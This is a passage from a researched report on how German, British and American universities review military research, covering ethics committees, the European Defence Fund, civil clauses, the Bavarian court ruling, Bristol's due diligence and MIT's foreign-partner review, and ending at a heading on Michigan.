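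A university could ask its ethics committee to read a random sample of the contracts its funding office signed in a year. If the committee found no problems, the low number of cases would be good news. This check would be especially useful in computer science, where the latest survey identified only two cases during years when armies were paying close attention to AI.

The committees are getting new work while they are still adjusting to their existing work. Universities increasingly ask them about collaborations with China, which requires knowledge of Chinese institutions that few members have. In their guide, the DFG and the Leopoldina warn that not every committee has the expertise, and point to a national platform that the German Science Council, a government advisory body, has proposed for such advice. If German politicians get the additional defense research they have been calling for,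 the same committees will be the obvious ones to review it.

### The European Defence Fund's own screening

German and Belgian universities can also receive military money from the European Union, which carries out its own ethics review of the projects it funds. The EU set aside nearly €8 billion for the European Defence Fund for 2021 to 2027. The fund pays for research and the development of military equipment, mostly through consortia from several countries, which universities can join alongside arms companies.

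A consortium submits an ethics self-assessment with its proposal. Before anyone signs the funding agreement, the European Commission must screen the proposal based on this assessment, with help from independent experts, including specialists in defense ethics. If a project raises serious issues, the experts examine it more closely. The Commission can add conditions to the agreement or reject the proposal.

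This review is better placed than those at most universities. It covers every project the fund supports, whether or not the researchers noticed a problem. The reviewers see the full proposal, including all the partners and the military requirement the work is meant to meet, while a campus committee may see only its own professor's share. The Commission also makes its conditions part of a contract.

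The fund also has a red line, which the DFG and the Leopoldina decided against. The regulation that established the fund in 2021 rules out support for weapons that international law prohibits and for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible, so the fund can pay for a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react.

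The regulation requires only that meaningful human control be possible, so a weapon could comply if it has a mode in which an operator approves each strike, even if an army might later switch that mode off. It doesn't define "meaningful". It also refers to strikes against humans, so people could disagree about whether it covers a drone that selects tanks as targets, since tanks usually have people in them.

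University work is even less likely to fall under the exclusion, because universities seldom build the whole weapon. A group might contribute the network that recognizes vehicles, while one company builds the drone and another writes the software that decides when to attack. The network alone does not select or engage targets. A reviewer in Brussels would have the entire consortium's plan and could ask how the parts fit together. But if the group developed the network under a separate grant and the company used it afterward, the exclusion would not apply to the group's work.

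The Commission is also not a neutral judge of whether the work should happen. The fund exists to strengthen Europe's defense industry, so its reviewers assume that military research is legitimate and ask whether a particular project is acceptable. That is reasonable for a defense fund, but a university that relies on their review accepts the same assumption. A professor who objects to military research as such would have to make the case on campus.

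## Civil clauses

A civil clause commits a university to peaceful or civilian research, which makes it easier for a professor there to argue against military research as such. A project can violate the clause because of its purpose, even if nobody misuses the results. Many clauses also bar defense money or any cooperation with the military, as Rieck (2024) notes in *Zeitenwende?*, a critical paper from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's conservative CDU party.

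### Origins and legal force

After the Second World War the Allies banned military research at what is now the Technical University of Berlin, whose department of military technology had worked for the Nazi war effort. According to *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026), the University of Bremen adopted the first voluntary civil clause in 1986. Defenders sometimes claim a longer history, and *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran, 2026) traces the oldest German clause to Kiel in 1665, after the Thirty Years' War.

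Twelve German universities had a civil clause in 2009, and more than 70 had one by mid-2026, according to *Civil Clause*, a guide by Paderborn University's student government (AStA). Rieck counted about 60 in 2024. Germany has about 400 universities and colleges, so fewer than one in five has a clause.

Five German states have at some time put a civil clause in their university laws. Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia later repealed theirs, and Rieck listed Thuringia, Bremen and Saxony-Anhalt as still having one in 2024. Elsewhere, civil clauses are universities' own rules, found for example in the constitution of the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt and in a faculty's bylaws at the University of Hamburg. Bremen added its clause to state law in 2015 because disputes over work with the arms industry had continued under the voluntary version.

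The consequences of breaking a civil clause matter more than where the clause is written. The Berlin university's version is unusually concrete. Its academic senate adopted the text in 1991, when the Allied rules lapsed. The state government quoted it in full in its reply to a parliamentary question, *Kooperationen von Hochschulen des Landes Berlin mit militärischen und sicherheitstechnischen Institutionen* (King, 2026). Applicants should declare that their project does not serve military purposes. If there is doubt, they must show that its aim is not primarily military. If doubt remains, the university will not administer the money or employ staff paid from it. The senate acknowledged that it could not stop outsiders from misusing published results.

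The University of Kassel gave no additional money to researchers whose projects broke its civil clause, according to *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the website of the staff campaign Zivile Universität Kassel. Withholding that money would do little to deter researchers whose sponsors paid the full cost.

A strict clause can also be hard for outsiders to check. King asked the Berlin government which defense contracts the city's universities had held since 2015, and the government replied that it had no information.

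### The Darmstadt checklist

TU Darmstadt has a more detailed procedure than most. Under its clause, research, teaching and studies "exclusively pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes", and researchers should direct the development of technical systems toward civilian use. The university's ethics commission, set up in 2010, reviews studies of people and judges whether projects comply with the clause. Researchers first work through a checklist of eight questions with guidance notes.

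*Completing the Zivilklausel checklist*, TU Darmstadt's notes, distinguishes goals from purposes. Goals are the general ends that using the research would serve, and can be peaceful or military. Purposes are the specific uses for which researchers tailor or optimize a result, and can be civilian or military. If a group tunes a vehicle detector to find tanks, the purpose is military, but the goal could still be peaceful if UN peacekeepers wanted the detector to monitor a ceasefire.

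According to the notes, research with a military purpose can be compatible with the clause if it serves a peaceful goal. The clause itself, read literally, is stricter and requires both peaceful goals and civilian purposes. The notes allow four military purposes, which are protection, supply, intelligence and immediate defense, but define each narrowly. Immediate defense covers only the kind of weapon that police need, so a drone that hunts tanks would not qualify even if its only user were an army resisting an invasion. Protection does not cover armed intervention in another country to protect its people.

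If the computer scientist with the aerial images worked at Darmstadt and had a basic research grant from the German defense ministry, she would answer the eight questions roughly as follows.

1. *Is the project pure research only?* She would probably say yes and skip to the fifth question, as the notes instruct. A colleague could object that the notes list pattern recognition and "distance reconnaissance" as application-related research with dual use. If she accepted the objection, she would have to answer the next three questions too.
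2. *Does it have peaceful objectives?* The project must not undermine nonviolent ways of settling conflicts or risk supporting the use of force. The notes tell her to consider the planned applications and what she is optimizing for. Counting rooftops would pass. If the ministry's call mentioned finding targets, she would have a problem.
3. *Does it serve only civilian purposes?* The clear examples in the notes include groundwater, passenger cars and Goethe's love poetry. Police use of force also counts as civilian. With a defense ministry paying for a method that can find parked aircraft, she could hardly say yes.
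4. *If military purposes are possible, do they go beyond protection, supply, intelligence and immediate defense?* Intelligence here means only identifying threats. Noticing that aircraft were gathering near a border would probably qualify, but choosing which of them to bomb would not.
5. *Is it set up so that its likely applications are peaceful?* The notes suggest designing military uses out, for example by building rescue robots that nobody can armor or solar panels that nobody can camouflage. This is much harder with software. She could leave vehicles out of the training data, but anyone could retrain the published network to find them, as developers in Ukraine have done with YOLO.
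6. *Is the sponsor a military body or an arms company?* Yes. This does not rule the project out, but it means that she must answer the next question.
7. *Could the group become dependent on this money?* One three-year grant probably wouldn't do it. If her group had relied on the ministry for ten years, she would find it harder to refuse a request that conflicted with the clause. The notes also count losing influence over how others use the results as a form of dependence.
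8. *Could military secrecy delay or restrict publication?* No, because she will publish everything. Otherwise the notes would treat the secrecy as a clear sign that the project had gone beyond dual use to military use.

Her project would be borderline. Her promise to publish counts in its favor, while the sponsor and the ease of retraining the network count against it. The checklist has no passing score because its stated purpose is to find possible problems, not to exclude research.

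Darmstadt only partly exempts basic research. A researcher who answers yes to the pure research question skips the second, third and fourth questions but still has to consider the project's likely applications and its sponsor. The notes give number theory as an example of pure research, but if a defense ministry paid for it, "the purpose of research would be military".

The notes also give examples of military AI that are hard to reconcile. Under the second question, they list "problematic" algorithms that help combat drones tell combatants from civilians, alongside armored fighting robots and landmines. Under the fourth, they suggest that distinguishing combatants and preventing civilian deaths could count as protection. The same network could do both jobs, and a drone designer might say that the whole point was to protect civilians. The commission would need to know whether the network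 would warn a patrol or select targets, which a proposal for basic research might not specify.

### Who asks the commission

A researcher with a borderline project can add a written explanation to the file that goes through the university's administration, send the application or contract to the ethics commission for a vote, or drop the project. TU Darmstadt invites researchers to consult the commission if the checklist raises doubts, but leaves the choice to them.

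The commission can therefore be well informed about the cases it gets, since it can read the contract, and it can get involved before anyone signs. But it depends on researchers to report their own doubts. A professor who was sure her work was harmless, or who badly wanted the money, could explain the problem away in a paragraph and never face a vote.

The commission works confidentially and reports to the academic senate once a year in aggregated form. The university's description of the commission does not give the number of cases. An aggregate report can show senators how often the commission objected, but they need project details to judge whether it was right.

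Hamburg's faculty of mathematics, informatics and natural sciences recommends the Darmstadt checklist to its researchers. Under its own civil clause, the faculty contributes only to peaceful goals and civilian purposes. In Universität Hamburg's *Civil Clause*, the faculty asks its members to consider the clause for themselves and to be as open as possible about their results and funding. They should also discuss dual use openly in their teaching. The dean's office may ask for information about compliance and comment on it in the annual accounts, but the faculty describes no vote on projects and no penalty.

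In October 2025 Hamburg's student parliament condemned the faculty's cooperation with Thales, a French arms company, as a breach of the clause and demanded that it end immediately. Its resolution, *Prüfung auf Einhaltung der Zivilklausel!* (Studierendenparlament der Universität Hamburg, 2025), blamed the university's financial troubles for gaps in teaching that companies were trying to fill. The students also criticized the university's leaders for keeping a related motion off the academic senate's agenda.

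It is hard to tell whether the cooperation broke the clause, because the students did not describe it in their resolution and Thales also makes civilian products, such as air traffic control systems. Darmstadt's sixth question covers the arms business of a broader company, so it would at least have prompted someone to find out which part of Thales was involved. The students' complaint about the motion is also serious, because the faculty's clause relies on open discussion and the academic senate is an obvious place for it.

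### May a university limit research freedom?

Lawyers who consider civil clauses illegal start their argument from Article 5 of the German constitution, which declares research and teaching free. Defenders of the clauses dispute most of the steps that follow.

The argument against civil clauses begins with the claim that research freedom belongs to each researcher. Defenders of the clauses agree, but add that universities have this freedom too and use it when they decide what kind of research to do.

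Critics say that a public university is a state institution, so its rules can violate a professor's freedom just as a law can. Horn (2012) argues that it makes no difference whether a legislature imposes the clause or the university's own committees adopt it. Defenders can reply that the cases differ because academics take part in the university's decisions and can change them.

The critics then argue that a clause restricts research. Whether it does depends on the clause. TU Berlin's refusal to administer money or employ staff would stop most laboratory projects. At Darmstadt, a researcher who fills in the checklist can still decide whether to ask for a vote. This part of the legal argument is therefore stronger against universities that enforce their clauses more effectively.

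Finally, critics hold that a university can't justify a general restriction. Rieck calls civil clauses a deep intrusion into research freedom and says that a university may limit that freedom only for particular projects, after showing a real danger. The Bavarian government adds that the constitution itself provides for armed forces. Brosius and colleagues answer that the constitution also commits Germany to peace and bans preparations for a war of aggression. Those provisions are a good reason to refuse some projects, but it is much harder to see how they would justify refusing research for lawful defense.

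Rieck does not object to review itself. He would let universities regularly examine specific projects for their military consequences, preferably within the faculty or institute, where people know the work. Darmstadt's commission does something fairly close to this when a researcher asks it for a vote.

### The Bavarian ruling

Bavaria banned civil clauses in a 2024 law to support the Bundeswehr. The law states that universities may not restrict research to civilian uses and "should" cooperate with the Bundeswehr. It also required them to cooperate whenever the state's science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, found this necessary for national security. More than 200 plaintiffs, led by the education union GEW, challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court, using a procedure that lets anyone ask the court to review a state law for violations of fundamental rights.

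Some reports described the outcome as permission to ban civil clauses, including Stemmler (2026), in *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*. The court's actual decision, Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), was narrower. The judges dismissed that part of the complaint as inadmissible because the plaintiffs had not adequately shown how the ban could violate a fundamental right. The ban remains in force, and the judges explained why each argument against it failed:

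- *The individual researcher.* The ban applies to universities, so a professor can still choose to do only civilian research. The court concluded that the ban increases her freedom, because it removes a limit that the university would otherwise set.
- *The university's research freedom.* Universities can normally invoke this freedom against the state. But the court reasoned that a civil clause rules out some scientific work and does not protect researchers' independence. A university can't use its own freedom against that of its researchers.
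- *The university's self-government.* The court accepted that the ban affects universities' power to write their own rules. It did not decide whether they have an enforceable right to that power, because only a university could claim it and none was among the plaintiffs.

A Bavarian university could therefore still try to challenge the ban. This seems unlikely, because no university in the state had a civil clause, according to a German Peace Society spokeswoman quoted by Stemmler.

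The plaintiffs won on compulsory cooperation, and the court declared the duty void. Only the federal parliament may legislate on defense, and the court found that Bavaria had clearly and seriously overstepped its powers. It also held that the duty violated research freedom. Because the main problem was that the wrong legislature had acted, the court did not decide whether the federal parliament could impose a similar duty, but it noted that such a duty substantially limits universities' freedom.

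The court upheld the rule that universities "should" cooperate, because it is a general rule about universities' partners, not one specific to defense. The judges added that a researcher with a serious conflict of conscience can refuse to take part. Bavaria's science minister played down the defeat, saying that universities had started 30 voluntary projects with the Bundeswehr since the law took effect.

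The ruling does not make civil clauses illegal in other states, because the court was interpreting Bavaria's constitution and reviewing a ban on civil clauses rather than a clause itself. Its reasoning still helps critics of the clauses, because the judges described them as limiting research rather than protecting it.

That description leaves out the sponsor's influence. Brosius and colleagues put outside funding at about 28 percent of German university finance. They note that it pays mostly for temporary jobs, which gives researchers reason to produce what the next funder wants. Darmstadt's question about dependence addresses the same worry. If Brosius and colleagues are right, a clause could protect some researchers from pressure to do defense work while preventing others from doing work they had freely chosen. The court considered only the second effect.

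The Bavarian government also argued that the law prohibits only a total ban on military research, so a university could still focus on civilian research. If so, an advisory checklist might be legal even in Bavaria, although the court did not rule on this point.

### Rewriting the clauses

In April 2026 the German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents 272 universities, passed the resolution *Zur sicherheitsrelevanten Forschung und Entwicklung an Hochschulen*. It recommends an open, university-wide debate when research conflicts with a civil clause, so that members can reaffirm their shared values in a changed geopolitical situation. The rectors did not call on universities to abolish the clauses and left each one to decide for itself.

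The rectors use "security-relevant research" to mean work that helps protect society. The German ethics committees use the same phrase for work that someone could misuse to do harm, so a project can easily fit both definitions. The rectors share the view that "dual use" is losing its value as a category because almost any research could have civilian and military applications. That is a problem for a clause that only requires research to be civilian. Darmstadt's notes handle this better because they assume that many projects have both kinds of use and focus on what the researchers are optimizing for.

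Paderborn University's senate changed the university's civil clause on July 8, 2026. The old text committed research and teaching "exclusively" to civilian and peaceful purposes. Before the vote, the student government published a proposed replacement under which the university "contributes to a peaceful and democratic society". Almost no defense project would clearly violate wording like that. The student government attributed the change partly to a planned state law meant to strengthen defense research, and warned that a university with a strict clause might miss out on government money for dual-use projects.

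Tigge writes in *Stellungnahme zur Abschaffung der Zivilklausel*, a critical statement drafted for the student parliament, that the university's leaders justified the change mainly by arguing that civil clauses are unconstitutional. She says that they relied on the university's own employment lawyer and consulted no constitutional expert, and that the senate held no real debate at either of its two meetings on the subject. If her account is accurate, this was nearly the opposite of the process the rectors had recommended about ten weeks earlier. The legal argument was also weaker than it sounded because, although Horn and others share the leaders' view, the Bavarian court had not found any clause unconstitutional.

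Kassel came closer to the rectors' advice, though only after protests. Its old clause, in force since 2013, was worded much like Darmstadt's. A change to the university's constitution needs two senate votes. The first passed in June 2026, and the senate postponed the second from July to November to allow a wider discussion. On the eve of the final vote, Hog (2026) reported in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* that the new version no longer explicitly ruled out military research and instead appealed to researchers' responsibility. *Zivilklausel*, an episode of Universität Kassel's podcast, confirms that the senate changed the clause in early November.

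The wording passed in June also promised that the university would support researchers through an "orderly procedure". The old clause contained a ban that was hardly enforced. If the university sets up a serious procedure, reviewers might look at more defense projects than before, although they would have less reason to refuse them. The staff campaign wanted to keep the ban and add an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university. Such a commission would be the easiest target for critics of civil clauses to challenge on constitutional grounds, because it could stop a professor's project.

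The clause at Bremen, the university that started the voluntary movement, may be abolished next. On December 3, 2026, the CDU and the liberal FDP announced that they wanted to abolish it, Böhm reported. The state's science minister, a Green politician who proposed putting it into law in 2015, now wants to abolish it too.

Brosius and colleagues, writing for the group Scientists for Future, want universities to keep and further develop their civil clauses. They expect more military funding to bring secrecy, publication bans and self-censorship, and they want most military research done outside public universities. An openness rule could prevent much of the secrecy without a civil clause. Their other main argument is that the clauses are an essential guide for ethics committees. That role is harder to replace, because a committee without such a clause has no agreed position on military work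 to start from. The Jülich committee, for example, relied partly on its center's peace clause.

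## Due diligence on defense partners

A university without a civil clause still has to decide which outside organizations to work with. It usually starts with due diligence, an administrative check on a partner before signing a contract. Compliance staff look into who owns the company, whether it has broken the law, who else could get the university's data and inventions through it, and how the relationship would look in the press.

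Due diligence examines the partner and the risks it poses to the university, such as a fine, a lost grant or a scandal, whereas ethics review considers what the research could do to other people. Either can stop a project before it starts. Ethics committees are mostly academics, but administrators usually carry out due diligence and decide the result. If a drone manufacturer offered to pay for the aerial-images project, staff could establish that the company was solvent and law-abiding without asking what it wanted the detector for.

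### How Bristol checks a partner

The University of Bristol, in England, has documented its due diligence extensively. *Due Diligence on Third-Party Suitability* (Desai and McKervey, 2023), written by two of its compliance managers for other research administrators, explains why the university was rebuilding its system. Research, education, donations, finance and procurement each had their own checks, which sometimes led to contradictory decisions, and nobody assessed the combined risk. Some breaches of new national security and export rules could also bring unlimited fines or prison. After 42 interviews and five workshops, the project team designed a single process that starts with an early conversation, followed by a review and a decision.

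The team excluded value judgments from the project. This limit is defensible because a compliance officer can look up a company's subsidiaries but has no special authority to judge whether making missiles is wrong. It also means that an arms company with its paperwork in order should pass due diligence.

Senior engineering academics at Bristol asked whether they should keep working with a state-sponsored Chinese technology company. The university decided not to work with it on artificial intelligence, cryptographic authentication or facial recognition. Desai and McKervey attributed the decision to press reports about national security, the risk to the university's reputation, and confusion caused by not having a defined position. They did not cite a law that required it.

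In another case, a multinational company wanted an agreement with Bristol on doctoral projects in pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and AI, but refused to identify its affiliates or to keep the university's inventions and materials separate from them. Bristol consulted a government advisory body, which reported concerns from the Ministry of Defence. Staff had to weigh a promising partnership against the need to look security-conscious to the government. The military can therefore influence due diligence on research it doesn't sponsor.

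Desai and McKervey had more trouble with a defense company whose civilian arm developed travel and traffic systems. Students had protested against working with defense companies, and staff struggled to get an assurance that research for the civilian arm would not also strengthen the military arm. The two managers presented this case to their audience as an open question. Their process could identify the problem, but deciding whether it mattered would have required a value judgment.

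### The 2024 senate paper

On June 17, 2024, Bristol's academic senate received a paper on defense industry partners. According to the paper, the university had received about £9 million from defense-linked partners since 2021. It also trained groups of PhD students in AI through doctoral centers with Airbus and Thales. The university's executive had what the paper called a "position of not having a position" on such partners.

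Campaigners put the value of the University of Bristol's partnerships with arms companies much higher than the university does. *University of Bristol to join new defence alliance* (Brown, 2026), an article in the student newspaper, reported protesters' claim that these partnerships were worth more than £75 million. The Bristol Cable (2025), a local news outlet, cited a campaign group's database that lists the university's ties with 57 arms companies, including 42 active research partnerships. The totals may differ partly because campaigners can count the whole value of a project that an arms company has joined, while the university counts only what the company pays.

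The campaigners had to build their database from freedom of information requests. *Conflicted and confused* (Collin, Wright and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the public policies of 24 leading British universities on money from industries that harm health, and counted arms among them. It found that most of the universities did not publish their research income by source. Edinburgh did, and its figures for 2015–16 include £283,750 from the American arms company Lockheed Martin.

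Under a "position of not having a position", lawful projects go ahead and each professor chooses whether to take part, much as under Stanford's rule on individual conscience. A university can defend that policy openly, but it is harder to call it impartial. Bristol's research committee objected to the word "impartiality", which fitted badly because Bristol already refused tobacco money and had restricted AI work with a Chinese company. The university was willing to judge some partners but had decided not to judge arms companies.

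Students wanted the university to bar work that was mainly about armaments, a much narrower demand than a German civil clause. Airbus could still have paid for research on airliner wings, and probably for most AI research, because a general method for finding objects in pictures is not mainly about armaments. The bar would have stopped a contract to adapt that method to a missile. Few contracts in an AI department are likely to be that explicit, so the bar would have been easy for the university to accept but would have achieved little for the students.

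### The tobacco argument

Universities that decline to judge arms companies usually cite academic freedom, as the University of Bristol does. In its public statement, *Relationships with organisations operating in the defence sector*, the university says it will not prohibit lawful research collaborations with any public, private, voluntary or commercial organization.

But Bristol refuses money from the whole tobacco industry, whose business is lawful, and doesn't believe that this violates academic freedom. Critics can therefore argue that Bristol could also refuse money from arms companies without violating it.

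The university replies that a major funder required the tobacco ban. Desai and McKervey did not name the funder in their presentation, but the condition they described closely matches Cancer Research UK's *Tobacco industry funding to universities*. The charity will not support researchers who take tobacco money, or those who work near enough to them that they might share equipment. It may withdraw existing grants if someone breaks the policy. A university's own association with the industry is a key criterion in the charity's decisions on major new funding.

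This reply explains why Bristol adopted the ban, but it does not answer the argument. If professors have a right to accept lawful money, a charity's threat can make that right expensive to respect but can't remove it. The University of Bristol's *Research Governance and Integrity Policy* (2025) openly includes this financial concern. Under the policy, the university refuses money that would materially harm its interests, "in particular its ability to raise funds or obtain grants", and tobacco is the only example given.

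A university's ban on tobacco funding arguably protects more research than it prevents, because one tobacco grant could cost a cancer group in the same building its funding. A ban on arms companies would mostly remove research, unless another large funder threatened to withdraw its money over arms funding. Cancer Research UK points out that cigarettes kill most of the people who use them as recommended, and that the tobacco industry has funded research to block health policy. Someone who believes that a country needs weapons to defend itself can consistently support a tobacco ban and oppose an arms ban. The tobacco argument shows that Bristol may refuse an industry's money, but not that it should refuse money from arms companies.

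The tobacco rule is also a poor comparison for the students' demand. It concerns who pays, so a professor can still study cigarettes with money from elsewhere. The students asked for a rule about the subject of the work, which restricts inquiry more directly even if it affects fewer projects. Bristol's handling of the Chinese technology company is a closer precedent, because the university ruled out particular fields of research with that company, apparently without an ultimatum from a funder.

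To copy the tobacco rule, Bristol would have to define an arms company. Cancer Research UK generally counts a company as part of the tobacco industry if at least 10 percent of its revenue comes from tobacco. The same threshold for military products would probably cover both Airbus and Thales, including their civilian research. Bristol already bars its endowment from investing in companies that earn more than 10 percent of their turnover from anti-personnel weapons, but it has no comparable limit for research funding. Collin and colleagues found that several other universities had restricted their investments after student campaigns, but none of them had set similar limits on research income.

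Some universities review projects more closely because of who sponsors them. Collin and colleagues found that York might send proposals involving the defense sector to an ethics panel, and that the London School of Economics gave closer ethics review to proposals involving "caution" industries, including arms and fossil fuels. Durham flagged cases in which a funder's motives conflicted with the university's values. Under such rules, administrators can refer a weapons maker's proposal to a committee that is allowed to discuss the moral question. But Collin and colleagues reviewed written policies, so it is unclear how often universities followed them.

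The University of Dundee bars staff from accepting research money from a source that "can be considered unethical, immoral or associated with serious ill health", and it requires someone to consider whether the results could be misused before it accepts an award. This rule covers more than Bristol's but gives administrators less guidance, because two of them could easily disagree about whether the same arms company is immoral.

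### From no position to an alliance

Bristol did not adopt the students' bar. According to the University of Bristol's *Meeting of Senate Minutes* (2024), the senate heard in October 2024 that a statement of the university's stance was on its website and that staff were preparing a university-wide proposal. The chair of the ethics committee was working on the proposal with the research office, with input from the head of the school that includes aerospace engineering. The head would know the industry well, but the school also had a good deal to lose from a strict rule.

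The University of Bristol's *'Virtual' Meeting of Senate Minutes* (2024) include an update on strengthening research ethics, which covered clearer procedures, more guidance for staff and new ethics officers in each school. The minutes do not mention defense under that item. The senate was due to hear more in December.

A year later, the University of Bristol's senate received a "University Framework for Assessing Defence Sector Collaborations" as the third annex to a research committee report. The university gave the whole report fifteen minutes on the agenda and asked senators only to note it (University of Bristol, 2025). The university's *Meeting of Senate Minutes* (2025) record no discussion of the framework.

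The framework has applied since 2026. In its public statement, Bristol says the framework rests on principles the senate endorsed and provides for systematic consideration of human rights, likely benefits, possible harms and the university's values. This is a substantial change from the 2023 project, which had excluded value judgments. In effect, Bristol has added an ethics review for one industry to its due diligence. The university does not say in the statement who applies the framework, whether they can refuse a project or whether they will publish their decisions, so outsiders can't yet tell how strong it is.

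Bristol also says in the statement that its work with defense organizations either relates to their civilian business or has another socially beneficial purpose, such as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This is hard to verify for AI, which the university acknowledges can have military uses. Its compliance staff had reported in 2023 that it was difficult to keep a company's civilian and military sides apart.

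By then the University of Bristol was also taking a position on defense research in general. Its trustees considered "National Security and Defence Research" at a meeting in March, according to the university's *Meeting of Senate Minutes* (2026). On July 13 the government launched the Defence Universities Alliance, which is meant to support defense research and train people for the industry. The government chose Bristol and 34 other universities from almost 100 applicants, according to the university's *Bristol one of 35 UK universities to partner in new defence alliance*.

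The Ministry of Defence's *DUA Charter* (2026) commits member universities to "actively growing" research and development in fields relevant to defense. Under its *DUA Application Guidance* (2026), the ministry also screens prospective members to make sure that their research and collaborations do not strengthen adversaries or create weaknesses in critical infrastructure. American defense agencies screen individual professors in a similar way, but the ministry checks the whole university.

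Evelyn Welch, the University of Bristol's vice-chancellor, said that joining the alliance reflected the strength of Bristol's existing work and that the university remained committed to academic freedom, ethical standards and transparency. According to Brown, the campaign group Demilitarise Education objected that the alliance would make universities dependent on arms funding and push them to align with military priorities.

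The charter's commitment to growth doesn't oblige Bristol to accept any particular project, so reviewers using the new framework could still turn one down. But they would be working for a university that had promised to do more defense research. The ministry is also working with the country's main public research funder to direct more support to defense. Bristol refuses tobacco money because it could endanger other grants. As defense becomes a larger part of public research funding, the same concern gives administrators a reason to welcome arms companies.

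### MIT's review of foreign partners

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) includes faculty in its partner checks and has reviewers ask how someone might use the research, but only for some foreign partners. In April 2019 it introduced a review for "elevated-risk" international projects. It also announced that it would not accept new engagements with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE or renew existing ones, as The Tech (2019), MIT's student newspaper, reported. Tom's Hardware's *MIT Separates Itself From Huawei, ZTE* quotes the reason, federal investigations into sanctions violations. This is an ordinary due diligence reason that would apply equally to a company in any industry.

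MIT's *Elevated-risk project review process* covers projects with funding from China (including Hong Kong), Russia or Saudi Arabia, projects in which MIT staff or students work in those countries, and collaborations with people or organizations from them. It applies to formal agreements but not to informal contacts. In 2019 MIT's vice president for research, Maria Zuber, told The Tech that small projects were exempt. The current description has no such exemption for projects under a formal agreement.

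Three groups take part, as set out in MIT's *Elevated-risk review process* (2024):

- The International Advisory Committee, made up of faculty, carries out an academic review of all Chinese, Russian and Saudi engagements and selected others.
- The International Coordinating Committee, made up of staff and a vice provost, carries out what MIT calls a "Compliance+" review.
- The Senior Risk Group, made up of the vice president for research, the general counsel and the vice provost, considers the risks.

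MIT's reviewers can draw on country specialists, technology experts, temporary faculty committees and MIT's Washington office. A separate committee reviews gifts from the three countries.

MIT's elevated-risk review adds to the usual export control and conflict-of-interest checks. Under *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* (2024), reviewers consider whether someone could use MIT's discoveries against the national security of the United States, or use the results to infringe on political, civil or human rights in the foreign country. This kind of speculation is routine at MIT, but American human-subjects boards and Stanford's policy rule it out.

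If a Saudi ministry paid for the aerial-images project, MIT's reviewers would have to consider who might use the detector to track whom. The sponsor would not trigger the review if it were the US Air Force or an American arms company, even if Saudi Arabia were one of the company's main customers. MIT let researchers choose whether to join the Air Force's AI accelerator, which was funded in the year the review began.

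MIT has reasons to treat the two sponsors differently. The US military answers to an elected Congress and to courts, which an American university may reasonably trust more than Saudi government institutions. MIT also designed the review partly for an audience in Washington. MIT (2024) listed credibility with outsiders, "especially in DC", among its aims, along with avoiding unnecessary embarrassment to potential partners. Trust in Congress is a reason to expect a different answer about the Air Force, but reviewers could still ask how it might use the results. They already have a faculty committee and a written list of risks to work from.

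## Votes by faculty, staff, students and governing boards

At MIT a small faculty committee helps review projects from three countries. At other universities, academic senates, governing boards, unions and entire student bodies have voted on military research. Some of these votes are binding, so the university's officers must act on them. Others are advisory, meaning that a body such as a faculty senate gives its opinion and someone else decides. Unions and student referendums usually have no formal role in research decisions, so administrators can ignore the results, though doing so may be unpleasant.

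### Who can bind a university

In the United States, a governing board of trustees or regents has final authority. The board normally delegates contracts to the president, who delegates most of them to the research office. Faculty senates have whatever power the board or the president has given them. At the University of Washington, a faculty council can block a restricted project before the proposal goes out, while at Mānoa the senate's vote on the Navy laboratory was only advisory. Students have even less power. In a Yale referendum, 76 percent of voters wanted the university to sell its investments in weapons makers, but the decision belongs to 16 trustees, according to The Nation's *Yale Students Voted to Divest, but What’s Next is Unclear*.

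Most British universities have a council, which runs the institution and has many outside members, and a senate of academics, which deals with teaching and research. Cardiff's senate is formally responsible for "all matters having academic implications", but one of its members told Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site, that the senate had no chance to discuss an agreement on a campus in Kazakhstan. Administrators could also agree to a military partnership without the senate discussing it.

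Research Professional News' *100 staff voted to keep the £75 levy* describes Oxford's Congregation, a large assembly of academics and other staff, as the university's sovereign body. In June 2024 Congregation rejected a resolution by 139 votes to 130, but a request for a ballot of the whole membership suspended the result, according to the University of Oxford's *Congregation Meeting, 25 June 2024* (2024). Members can also ask questions, but these carry much less weight. When some asked about investments in defense manufacturing in May 2024, the rules allowed no debate on the reply.

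German academic senates have more direct power than most American and British ones. They can usually write rules into the university's constitution, as Kassel's senate did when it rewrote the civil clause. Professors, other staff and students all have seats, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1973 that professors must have the decisive influence on matters directly concerning research. State law also limits what a senate can adopt, as in Bavaria. Professors' constitutional right to research freedom makes it hard for a senate to stop a particular lawful project.

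### Harvard's Cambridge Project

In 1969 the Defense Department offered $7.7 million for the Cambridge Project, which would use computers at Harvard and MIT for social and behavioral research. Harvard already allowed its professors to take this money as individuals because the work was unclassified. The university still had to decide whether to join MIT as an institutional sponsor, which would give it a share in running the project.

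Harvard president Nathan Pusey and the dean of the faculty agreed that an appointed committee would represent the professors. According to Magalif's critical news analysis in the Harvard Crimson, *Faculty Had to Fight to Discuss Defense-Tied Cambridge Project*, a subcommittee of eight voted 5–3 to join the Cambridge Project, and in December the full committee agreed, 11–8. Both bodies kept their recommendations secret. The next day Harvey Brooks, the subcommittee's chair, told a faculty meeting about the decision "for the information of the Faculty, not for action". Several professors protested, and Pusey agreed not to appoint Harvard's representatives until the faculty had debated the project on January 6.

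The majority on the subcommittee argued that Harvard people would take part in the project anyway, so the university should share control and responsibility. Opponents objected on both moral and legal grounds. Congress had just barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". They argued that either the project had such a function, which its supporters played down, or the department would soon have no right to fund it.

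Brooks was the dean of engineering and applied physics, a division that got more than 60 percent of its research money from the Defense Department. Two other members of the subcommittee headed units whose staff were applying to the project for funds. The committee could therefore claim to represent the faculty while having much closer ties to defense funding than most professors had. Harvard eventually stayed out of the project as an institution, but its professors remained free to take part.

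### Michigan's rule on killing

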